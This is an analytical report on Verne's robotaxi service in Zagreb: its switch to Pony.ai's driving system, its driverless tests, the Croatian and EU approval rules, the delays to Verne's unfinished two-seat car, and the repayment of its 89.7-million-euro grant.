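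The service opened eight days after the original deadline of 31 March. The deal more plausibly helped Verne get the five-month extension, since officials would find it easier to give more time to a company that was about to carry passengers. Verne would hardly have needed the extension if it had expected the deal to satisfy the authorities by the deadline. This explanation fits the dates, but no official has confirmed it.

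Pony.ai's tests started before the last week of March, so the change wasn't a rescue arranged that week. Verne could still have had the deadline in mind when it turned to Pony.ai in autumn 2025, because the deadline dated from 2021.

#### Whether a bought-in car could meet the conditions

The Road to Autonomy suggested that the deal could "in theory" meet the project's goal of creating a new mobility service, but warned that the 48-page State aid decision contained much more than that. The passage it quotes ties the research grant to the new vehicle, not to the transport service. A service using another company's car would therefore advance the part of the project that the grant did not pay for.

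Verne, as quoted by Juurikas, described the grant project as running from a "formulated technological concept" to a "system completed and qualified". These phrases correspond to levels 2 and 8 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological readiness, where level 9 is a system proven in actual use. The Arcfox robotaxi was in commercial service in China before Verne received one, so it had already reached level 9.

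Glas Slavonije reported that by September 2026 the authorities had accepted the prototypes and were still assessing the other targets. The table compares the main conditions with what the Arcfox service could offer.

| Condition | Could the Arcfox service meet it? |
|---|---|
| Develop a new Level 5 vehicle | No. BAIC and Pony.ai had developed the car, and its system is Level 4 |
| Build 60 verification prototypes | It did not need to, because Verne had built them as two-seat cars |
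| Produce self-driving cars adapted for passengers with disabilities | Doubtful, since BAIC produced the cars |
| Issue 50,000 vouchers for free rides | Possibly, if the authorities accepted rides in an Arcfox |
| Set up and operate specialised infrastructure | Possibly, since a depot can serve more than one kind of car |
| Run a transport service with fully autonomous cars | Doubtful while safety operators were on board |

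Whether Verne met the last condition depends on what "fully autonomous" means. A car with a safety operator might qualify if the term describes what the driving system can do. If it means a car that carries passengers without an operator, Verne was too late, because driverless passenger rides began in September, after the extended project had ended. tportal's *Verne* (2026) reports that the general public will have to wait until 2027 for these rides.

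Verne could still have used Pony.ai's equipment in its research, for instance by testing Gen-7 in some of its prototypes. But it would have struggled to argue that buying a fleet of finished cars and charging fares for rides in them was research.

When the project ended, no authority had ruled that the Arcfox service was enough. *Rimcu je jučer istekao rok, iz SAFU-a objasnili kakva je situacija* (Mrazović, 2026) reported on 31 August that SAFU would decide only after a final check and that Verne might have to return money. Four weeks later, HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) reported that Verne was to repay the entire 89.7 million euros because it had not met all its obligations. If the deal with Pony.ai was meant to save the grant, it failed, and the grant's conditions had given Verne little reason to expect it to work.

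### The explanations ranked

From strongest to weakest, the evidence for each as a reason to replace Mobileye in the Zagreb service is:

1. **Pony.ai's working service.** The difference between the two suppliers is well documented, and the partners themselves cited Pony.ai's proven technology. This explanation covers the driving system as well as the car.
2. **The unfinished two-seat car.** Verne clearly could not have opened with it in April 2026. But Mobileye Drive was available for testing in another vehicle, so this is a weaker reason for changing the driving system.
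3. **The promise of a 2026 launch.** Pejković plainly cared about it, and it made a finished robotaxi more attractive. It left Verne free to open much later in the year.
4. **Uber's money and passengers.** Verne welcomed both, but no evidence ties them to Pony.ai in particular.
5. **The grant deadline.** The date and the money were real. They might explain the timing of the announcement, but a bought-in car was a poor match for the conditions.
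6. **Mobileye's other customers.** Mobileye was busy with Volkswagen, but there is no direct evidence that Verne suffered for it.

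## The Zagreb service since April 2026 and the timetable

People in Zagreb could book and pay for robotaxi rides in Verne's app from 8 April 2026. The cars ran from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. with a safety operator on board. They covered about 90 square kilometres around the city centre, including the airport, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. Verne had tested Mobileye's system in an area of the same size that also included the airport, so it seems to have kept its service area when it changed supplier.

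Pony.ai said in April that booking through Uber would follow "soon". It started 19 weeks later, on 19 August (Popa, 2026, *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*). Uber's customers got the same cars, still with a licensed safety operator behind the wheel. The Slovenian article *Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati* noted that they did not get Verne's two-seater. The partners planned to name the next European cities before the end of the year.

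### How much people used it

By August, Verne had counted "thousands" of rides. In mid-October it put the total since April at more than 5,000 (Mrazović, 2026, *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*), or about 27 a day over 188 days. The service opened with 10 cars, and as of August Verne had not disclosed the fleet's current size. If it still had 10 cars, each averaged fewer than three rides a day. Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 orders a day in February.

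So few rides would not cover the cost of a car, let alone the wages of a safety operator. But Verne was running a small trial service, and the size of the fleet may itself have put customers off. If $n$ free cars are scattered at random over an area $A$, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is roughly:

$$d\approx\frac12\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}}$$

For 10 cars in 90 square kilometres, this gives a straight-line distance of 1.5 kilometres, and the distance by road is longer. With 30 cars, the number Verne plans for 2027, the straight-line distance falls to about 900 metres.

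To judge how well the cars drove, one would need to know how often the safety operators took over and whether the cars had any collisions. The number of rides does not show this, and Popa noted that Verne had not broken its figure down.

### Driverless test rides

On 10 September, 22 days after Uber bookings began, Verne and Pony.ai started test rides with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars drove 22 kilometres between the airport and the Buzin business district, where Verne has its offices (Matanović, *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom*, 2026). The companies called this the first such test on public roads in Europe. Only invited passengers could take part (Avto-magazin, *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem*, 2026).

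Reports disagree about whether customers could book these rides. Popa wrote that passengers booked them in the Uber app. Matanović and *Verne i Pony.ai započeli potpuno autonomne testne vožnje u Zagrebu* (Poslovni dnevnik, 2026) reported that the rides were not commercial and not available in either app. The Croatian reports are probably right, because they address the point directly. Popa may have confused the tests with the Uber service that had opened three weeks earlier.

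A fixed route is much easier to drive than the trips in the paid service, which takes passengers between any two points in its area. Engineers can study every junction on 22 kilometres of road in advance and drive through each one repeatedly. Verne and Pony.ai planned to extend the driverless area over the following months until it matched the area of the paid service.

Journalists tried the cars in October. In *Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača* (2026), Vitas described a ride on a rainy morning and called the car's behaviour flawless. Verne had limited the speed to 80 km/h for the tests, so the car avoided the bypass and took the road towards Velika Gorica. Mrazović also had a smooth ride, with no sudden braking. But two good rides are weak evidence of safety. A system that crashed once in every 1,000 hours would have a terrible record, yet it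 would complete 1,999 out of 2,000 half-hour trips without a crash.

Vitas rode in an Arcfox from which Verne had removed the front passenger seat. He called it a two-seater, which could give the impression that it was Verne's own vehicle.

Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the system's map included every sign, pedestrian crossing, cycle path and tram track. Pejković told Vitas that Pony.ai had designed its technology for Chinese cities, where the laws and driving habits are very different, and that adapting it had taken time, though he didn't say how long.

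Verne next wanted to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across Zagreb, at first only for its own employees. It planned to open driverless rides to everyone in 2027, with a fleet of 30 cars.

### How Verne supervises an empty car

The car will not set off until all the doors are closed and the passenger has fastened the seat belt. It then chooses a route, taking account of the weather, road conditions and closures. The driving system makes every decision during the ride, while Verne's operators watch from an operations centre connected to every car.

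If a fallen tree blocks the road, the car has to detect it and stop without help. An operator at the centre can then look at the situation, speak to the passenger and suggest another route.

Remote operators cannot steer or brake, so they can't do the most important part of a safety operator's job. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, a safety operator could brake, but a remote operator could only deal with the consequences. When Verne removes the safety operator, it relies on the driving system alone to prevent a crash.

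The advantage is lower cost. In China one Pony.ai assistant looks after about 30 cars, so in theory one person on duty could supervise the entire fleet planned for 2027. Verne would probably want more, at least at first, because two cars could get stuck at the same time.

### What Croatian permission covers

| Stage | Passengers | Person in the driver's seat | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides since 8 April 2026 | Anyone | Safety operator | In place, with a safety operator required |
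| Driverless tests since 10 September 2026 | Invited guests | None | In place under national rules, for non-commercial rides |
| Paid driverless rides, planned for 2027 | Anyone | None | Needs a change to Zagreb's traffic rules and the city's approval, among other conditions |
| Rides in Verne's two-seat car, no date | Not decided | None, as the car has no driver's controls | Not yet possible under Croatian rules, according to Cindrić |

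Matanović wrote that the law had required a safety operator until the September tests. But Verne's paid service still had operators on board in October, and in December the city was still preparing the rules that paid driverless rides would need.

Under Croatia's Road Transport Act, a robotaxi service needs the approval of the local authority, which must first decide how the vehicles may use its streets, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*. In *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, Antunović (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the city, under Mayor Tomislav Tomašević, had proposed a rule.

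The proposal would add one point and one article to the city's traffic regulations. It would let fully automated vehicles drive on any public road in the city open to motor vehicles. tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026) reported that the proposal does not list permitted streets or districts, limit the number of vehicles or set a starting date. It would apply to every operator, including Verne's competitors.

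This rule would be generous to Verne, but it is only a proposal so far, and adopting it would meet just one of the conditions for paid driverless rides. Verne's plan for 2027 is still possible, but it now depends on the authorities as well as on Pony.ai's software.

### Promised and actual dates

| When promised | What | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | First public showing of the car | Start of 2022 | June 2024 |
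| 2021 | Self-driving cars in service in Zagreb | 2024 | Test drives from June 2024, paid rides from 8 April 2026 |
| February 2024 | Tests of Mobileye Drive in Zagreb | 2024 | June 2024 |
| February 2024 | Service in Zagreb with Mobileye Drive | 2026 | Opened on 8 April 2026, with Pony.ai's system |
| February 2025 | Verne's first self-driving electric cars | 2026 | Prototypes only, with no passenger service by October 2026 |
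| About December 2025 | Robotaxis in Zagreb | Spring 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Booking through Uber | "Soon" | 19 August 2026 |
| October 2026 | Driverless rides for the public | 2027 | Not yet due |

The February 2025 promise comes from a Glas Slavonije headline about the Lučko factory. The others come from the companies' announcements or press reports of their plans.

The paid service opened 15 months late, measured from the end of 2024. Verne did keep its later promise of a 2026 launch, as Pejković rightly pointed out on opening day. But the launch he had promised in 2024 was more ambitious. The service could not have opened with safety operators at the controls of Verne's own two-seat car, so paid rides, driverless rides and rides in that car would all have begun on the same day.

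The Arcfox let Verne reach these milestones separately. Verne began paid rides in April and driverless rides, for invited guests only, in September. By early December it had not offered the public a driverless ride or carried paying passengers in its own car. Its 2021 plan cannot be considered fulfilled until it has done both, and even then the cars would be Level 4.

#### What the change of supplier may have advanced

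The change very probably let Verne start paid rides sooner, because it could open with a finished robotaxi. The time saved is harder to estimate, since Verne might otherwise have opened with Mobileye's system in another vehicle.

The change to Pony.ai plausibly also brought driverless rides forward. Verne started driverless tests with Pony.ai five months after opening its service, while in June MOIA was still testing its vans with Mobileye's system. The choice of supplier has less effect on when paid driverless rides can start, because Mobileye's cars would have needed the same change to Zagreb's traffic rules.

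There is no sign that the change brought rides in Verne's own car, a two-seater, any closer. Buying the Arcfox did not finish the two-seater or change the rules that keep it off the road. The change may even have made the two-seater less urgent, because Verne can now earn money without it. But the company is gaining experience running a fleet, which will be useful if its own car ever enters service.

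### The EU limit of 1,500 cars a year

A carmaker needs approval from only one EU country to sell an ordinary model in all of them. Popa reported that this EU-wide route is limited to 1,500 fully automated cars a year. The alternative is national permission, which is valid only in the country that grants it. Verne and Pony.ai want to put more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads, so the limit seems like a serious obstacle.

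The EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, allows up to 1,500 passenger cars of each type approved as a "small series" to enter service across the EU per year. This limit restricts how quickly a fleet of one type can grow, but it does not cap the fleet's size or the number of robotaxis in Europe.

For a fleet of $N$ cars divided evenly among $k$ types, the minimum number of calendar years is $N/(1500k)$, rounded up:

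| Fleet | With one type | With two types |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 5,000 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 7 years | 4 years |

A company could even register 1,500 cars in December and the other 500 in January. In the long run, old cars also need replacing. If each car lasts ten years, which is the design life of Pony.ai's computer, 1,500 new cars a year can sustain a fleet of at most 15,000 of one type.

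All operators of a vehicle type share its limit. If Pony.ai supplied the Arcfox to another European taxi company, those cars would count toward the 1,500. Verne's two-seater would be a separate type with its own limit, which gives Verne a small extra reason to finish it.

None of this affects Zagreb for now. Croatia permitted the driverless tests under its national rules, and 30 cars would be only 2 per cent of the annual limit. National approval would become a burden if Verne expanded to a dozen countries and had to repeat the process in each. EU approval wouldn't remove all of that work, because it covers the car, not the taxi service. Zagreb would still have to decide whether and where the cars could carry passengers.

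### Chinese driving systems in Europe

Gen-7 is in use on Croatia's roads despite its Chinese origin, and Zagreb's proposed rule would apply to all operators. The United States is much stricter about Chinese technology in vehicles.

The main concern is the data the cars collect. A Gen-7 car has cameras and microphones and drives past homes, offices and government buildings in Zagreb all day. Under EU data protection law, video of recognisable people is personal data. A company may send such data to China only with additional safeguards, because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own.

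Privacy depends on which recordings leave the car, where they are stored and who can open them. Verne's own staff monitor the cars, but Pony.ai's engineers have good reason to want recordings from Zagreb, because the company improves its system by studying difficult situations from the road. A sensible arrangement might keep the raw video in the EU and send abroad only data that identifies nobody.

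Verne also has a commercial reason to worry about future restrictions. Cindrić told Mrazović that Verne would not develop its own driving system, because it expects these systems to become more or less the same. If he is right, Verne can choose among suppliers on price. But if the EU restricted Chinese systems while the fleet consisted of Arcfox cars, Verne would have to replace the driving system and probably the cars.

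## Verne's two-seat vehicle and the repaid grant

Verne still intends to replace the Arcfox with its own two-seat car, but it no longer gives a date. In October 2026 its director of operations, Filip Cindrić, told Mrazović that the company was working continuously on the two-seater, which he called the "blue bespoke" vehicle, and wanted to put it on the road at some point. A month earlier, *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) had described it as a long-term plan.

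Verne was more definite in February 2025, when it expected its first cars in 2026. In March 2026, The Next Web still expected the factory to open that year. With less than three months of 2026 left, Cindrić named no year. Production is probably not close, since Verne was also about to ask investors for more money and had good reason to announce a production date if it had one.

| | State of the two-seat car in early December 2026 |
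|---|---|
| Prototypes | More than 60 built by November 2025 |
| Factory | Under construction when last reported, with no known opening |
| Production date | None announced |
| Approval for public roads | None, and Croatian rules do not yet allow for such a car |
| Driving system | No supplier named since March 2026 |

### The factory and the rules

Verne is building the factory at Lučko with the European company VGP, in a new business park called VGP Park Zagreb. Glas Slavonije reported in February 2025 that private money was funding the building and its equipment. Builders had put up most of the frame by the end of March, but there appears to be no public report that they have finished or that Verne has installed an assembly line.

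Cindrić said the car is not on the road partly because there are no suitable regulations. A robotaxi in Zagreb must still have a steering wheel, pedals and the other equipment a driver needs, even if nobody uses them. He said there were other obstacles too, so changing the law would not be enough.

His remark seems to conflict with a statement Verne had made six weeks earlier. On 1 September, the company listed Croatia's new rules on autonomous driving among the parts of the project that the authorities had verified, according to Glas Slavonije. Both statements can be true, because Croatia did change its laws to let a car drive itself, but by Cindrić's account they do not yet allow for a car that a human cannot drive, such as the Verne vehicle the reform was meant to help.

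An EU-wide approval might also let Verne put its two-seat vehicle on the road, within the limit of 1,500 cars a year that Popa described. Verne has not said that it has applied for one.

### No named driving system

Neither Verne nor any supplier has said since March 2026 which driving system the two-seat car will use. Mobileye is the last company publicly linked to it, in the annual report Mobileye filed in February 2026.

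The only option Cindrić has ruled out is Verne developing its own driving system. Even if all driving systems become much the same, as he expects, Verne's choice of supplier will still affect how it builds the car.

Verne can't settle the shape of the roof and nose, or order the tools to make them, until it knows which sensors they must hold. It may have chosen a supplier without announcing it. If it hasn't, that would be enough to explain the lack of a production date.

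Verne has sensible reasons to wait, since it is still learning how Gen-7 performs in Zagreb and driving systems have been getting cheaper.

### The new cabin in the Arcfox

For the driverless rides that began in September, Verne removed the Arcfox's front passenger seat. Alvarez reports that Verne added a large display, a touchscreen console for managing the ride, and extra places to store things and charge devices. Mrazović says passengers can follow the whole route on the display or use it for entertainment. The driver's seat, steering wheel and pedals remain.

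The layout's main idea comes from the two-seater, in which two passengers would sit facing a 43-inch display with plenty of legroom. Verne had promised films in that car, and Cindrić again gave watching films as an example of something people could do in a robotaxi but not while driving. He said Verne wanted to give passengers back the time they lost in traffic. Pejković wrote on LinkedIn that the interior felt like a "natural step in the evolution of a robotaxi".

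Much of Verne's original design could not carry over to the Arcfox. Verne wanted to use the space normally taken up by a driver, but the Arcfox still has a driver's seat there, which sits empty. The two-seater was also supposed to be compact, while the Arcfox is an SUV that takes up as much road for one passenger as for a family. The Arcfox has hinged doors instead of the sliding doors on Verne's car.

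The cabin is still useful to Verne because the company can make it distinctive. Another taxi company could order an Arcfox with Gen-7, and if Cindrić is right about driving systems, their quality will not distinguish one robotaxi service from another for long. Replacing a seat with a screen is also a cheap way to find out what passengers like before paying for the tools to produce a whole car.

Pejković told Mrazović that private investors had paid for the entire Arcfox project and that the public grant had gone only into developing the two-seater. The authorities therefore judged the grant by an unfinished car.

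### The accounts when the project ended

The project ended on 30 August 2026, so Verne had until 29 September to submit its final cost claim. On 31 August the Croatian news agency Hina asked Rimac what stage the project had reached but had received no answer by publication, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *SAFU se oglasio oko novčanih potpora Verneu i njihovom projektu robotaksija*.

SAFU did answer. The figures it released that day, in Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026), show how little of the money Verne had accounted for:

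| | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Grant awarded | 179.5 |
| Advance paid in July 2023 | 89.7 |
| Project costs SAFU had accepted | 17.1 |
| Part of the advance covered by those costs | 8.77 |
| Part of the advance not yet covered | 80.93 |

SAFU paid the advance before Verne had shown what it would spend it on. To keep the money, Verne had to submit costs that qualified under the rules, and each accepted euro of costs covered about 51 cents of the advance. Three years after the payment, it had covered less than a tenth. At the same rate, covering the rest would have taken further accepted costs of:

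$$(89.7-8.77)\times\frac{17.1}{8.77}\approx158\text{ million euros}$$

Verne may well have spent a large part of that sum on research. It had received about 230 million euros in all, made up of the advance and more than 140 million from private investors. But it could not count the factory or the Arcfox service as research. SAFU described its figures as the result of the checks completed so far, so other invoices may have been waiting for approval. With a month to go, the authorities had accepted very little of the spending, but this doesn't show that Verne wasted the money or left it unspent.

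Verne would have to return any part of the advance that it could not cover with accepted costs. If it had also missed its targets, SAFU could impose a further reduction (a "financial correction") or terminate the contract and require Verne to repay everything it had received. SAFU stressed that missing an obligation did not automatically mean repaying the full amount.

### Whether Verne has paid the money back

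On 1 September, Verne said it was ready to return the 89.7 million euros if the final assessment showed that it had not fully met its obligations. The company promised to inform the public once the authorities had finished.

Verne filed its final claim on 29 September, the last possible day, and asked for no more money. HRT reported that SAFU interpreted this to mean Verne would return everything it had received. Večernji.hr stated the repayment as fact in its headline, *Rimac vraća 89,7 milijuna eura! Verne predao ključnu dokumentaciju*.

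The next day, SAFU confirmed that Verne sought no costs in the claim, but it was still checking what Verne had achieved and how much of the advance it might have to repay, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova*.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If Verne submitted no new costs, it could not cover the remaining 80.93 million euros, and SAFU's rule requires it to return that money. Only the 8.77 million euros that Verne had already covered would still depend on the assessment. Verne should therefore have to repay between about 81 and 90 million euros, unless SAFU accepts costs from earlier claims that it was still checking. Verne has also given up the half of the grant that SAFU had not yet paid, which is 89.8 million euros.

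As of 13 October, Verne had not repaid the money. According to tportal's *Verne u Zagreb uvodi poptuno autonomnu vožnju* (2026), Pejković told Mrazović that SAFU was still assessing the project and that Verne was ready to return the whole amount if necessary. Reports over the previous two weeks had said that the money was going back, so he may have said "if necessary" because Verne was waiting for SAFU to set the amount. No later report appears to confirm a payment, though the grant was still on its way to being repaid in early December 2026.

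#### Why Verne claimed no costs

Verne has not publicly explained why it passed up its last chance to cover more of the advance. It may have lacked enough qualifying costs. It may also have expected to miss its targets and decided against collecting three years of invoices for money that SAFU could demand back anyway.

Full repayment might benefit Verne because the Commission's profit clause on the aid would make little sense once the company had returned all of it. Nobody has publicly suggested that this influenced Verne, though, and the company is far from making unexpectedly high profits.

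Verne's fares won't cover the bill. Alvarez reports that the service opened at a promotional price of 1.99 euros a ride. At that price, the 5,000 rides Verne had counted by October would have brought in about 10,000 euros.

Investors are the obvious source of money for the refund. Pejković said in October that Verne had raised more than 150 million euros privately, and 89.7 million is about 60 per cent of that. He was preparing a much larger round, in which Uber, Kia and a Saudi investment fund were ready to invest again, but he said this money would pay for expansion into other cities. He did not say what would pay for the refund or for finishing the two-seater. The refund will strain Verne's finances much less if the company still has part of the advance, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

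### Which obligations Verne missed

HRT reported that Verne had not met all its obligations but did not say which ones, and SAFU does not appear to have published a list. The best guide to them is Verne's statement of 1 September, which lists three targets that the authorities had not yet assessed.

Verne's clearest failure was not producing fully autonomous electric cars adapted for passengers with disabilities. It had built only prototypes of its own car, and it could hardly offer BAIC's Arcfox instead, even with the front passenger seat removed.

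Verne also had to issue 50,000 vouchers for free rides in fully autonomous vehicles to people with disabilities. Croatia's revised conditions required only a signed agreement to issue them, and signing one would have been much easier than providing the rides. At the pace of the Zagreb service up to October, 50,000 rides would take about five years, even if every passenger used a voucher.

The last of the three targets required specialised infrastructure to be in operation. Verne runs an operations centre and has a fleet on the road, which may meet part of this target, but it is impossible to tell without SAFU's findings.

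#### Whether the change of driving system mattered

None of the three targets mentions Mobileye or requires Verne to keep a particular supplier. Based on the public evidence, replacing Mobileye with Pony.ai did not itself breach Verne's obligations, and the unfinished car was enough for Verne to fall short.

Keeping Mobileye would probably not have saved the grant. Verne would still have needed a working factory and a finished car by August 2026, along with rules that allowed a car without a steering wheel.

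The change to Pony.ai could have indirectly affected the two-seater if engineers left it to work on the Arcfox, but there is no public evidence of this. The two-seater was already late when Pony.ai's cars seem to have arrived in Zagreb, with barely nine months of the extended project remaining.

### The dispute over public money

Critics of the project can point out that Croatia advanced 89.7 million euros for a new kind of car, and that three years later passengers in Zagreb ride in a Chinese one. Avto-magazin's *Rimcu se je iztekel rok* (2026) said that the project had missed one of its key deadlines and that Verne now had to show what it had done with the European money. It added that the project's future was not necessarily in danger, even if Verne had to return the full amount.

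Verne says it did most of what it had promised, citing the prototypes, the tests and the new rules on autonomous driving, all of which it says the authorities have verified. Pejković also said that Verne had gone through a very long approval process and would return whatever sum the authorities set. The offer to repay is the best part of this defence, because it would leave private investors with most of the loss. The new rules are a weaker point, since the Croatian state wrote them.

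Pejković's assurance that the grant went only into the two-seater is harder to check. SAFU had accepted 17.1 million euros of costs by the end of August, and Verne's final claim added none. Verne may have spent the whole advance on the car, but it did not document this in the final claim.

Repayment would also not quite restore the position of 2023. Verne has had the use of the advance for more than three years, at a time when the Commission put the project's cost of capital at 10 to 15 per cent a year. Over three years at the lower rate, money from investors would have cost Verne:

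$$89.7\times(1.10^3-1)\approx29.7\text{ million euros}$$

At 15 per cent, the figure is about 46.7 million euros. SAFU's published explanation does not mention interest. If SAFU charges none, Verne will have had an interest-free loan worth tens of millions of euros, and Croatia will have carried the risk that the company might fail before repaying it. The state's loss would be much smaller, about 8 million euros at 3 per cent a year, because governments borrow more cheaply than start-ups.

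Croatia may have benefited from the advance. It arrived in July 2023, seven months before Verne announced its first large round of private funding, and may have helped persuade those investors. Zagreb now has a robotaxi service, which most European cities lack, though Verne bought the cars rather than making them. The project was also supposed to produce research that others could use freely, but Verne did not mention any such results when it listed its achievements in September.

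The Commission approved the aid because it concluded that the project would not go ahead without it. If Verne returns the money and finishes the two-seater with private funds, that conclusion will look doubtful, although the advance may have kept the work going until investors were willing to take over. If Verne never finishes the car, the Commission will have been right that the project was unattractive to private investors.

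Croatia's finance minister, Tomislav Ćorić, said he did not know the details of the project but called the idea of autonomous vehicles, a research centre and production "worthy of every possible praise", IntelliNews reported. He was unsure whether Croatia could spend the recovered money on something else, because the deadline for completing the reforms and targets in the recovery plan had passed on 31 August. Croatia's payments from the EU depend on those targets. If the EU pays less because the robotaxi targets were missed, Verne's refund may only make up the difference.
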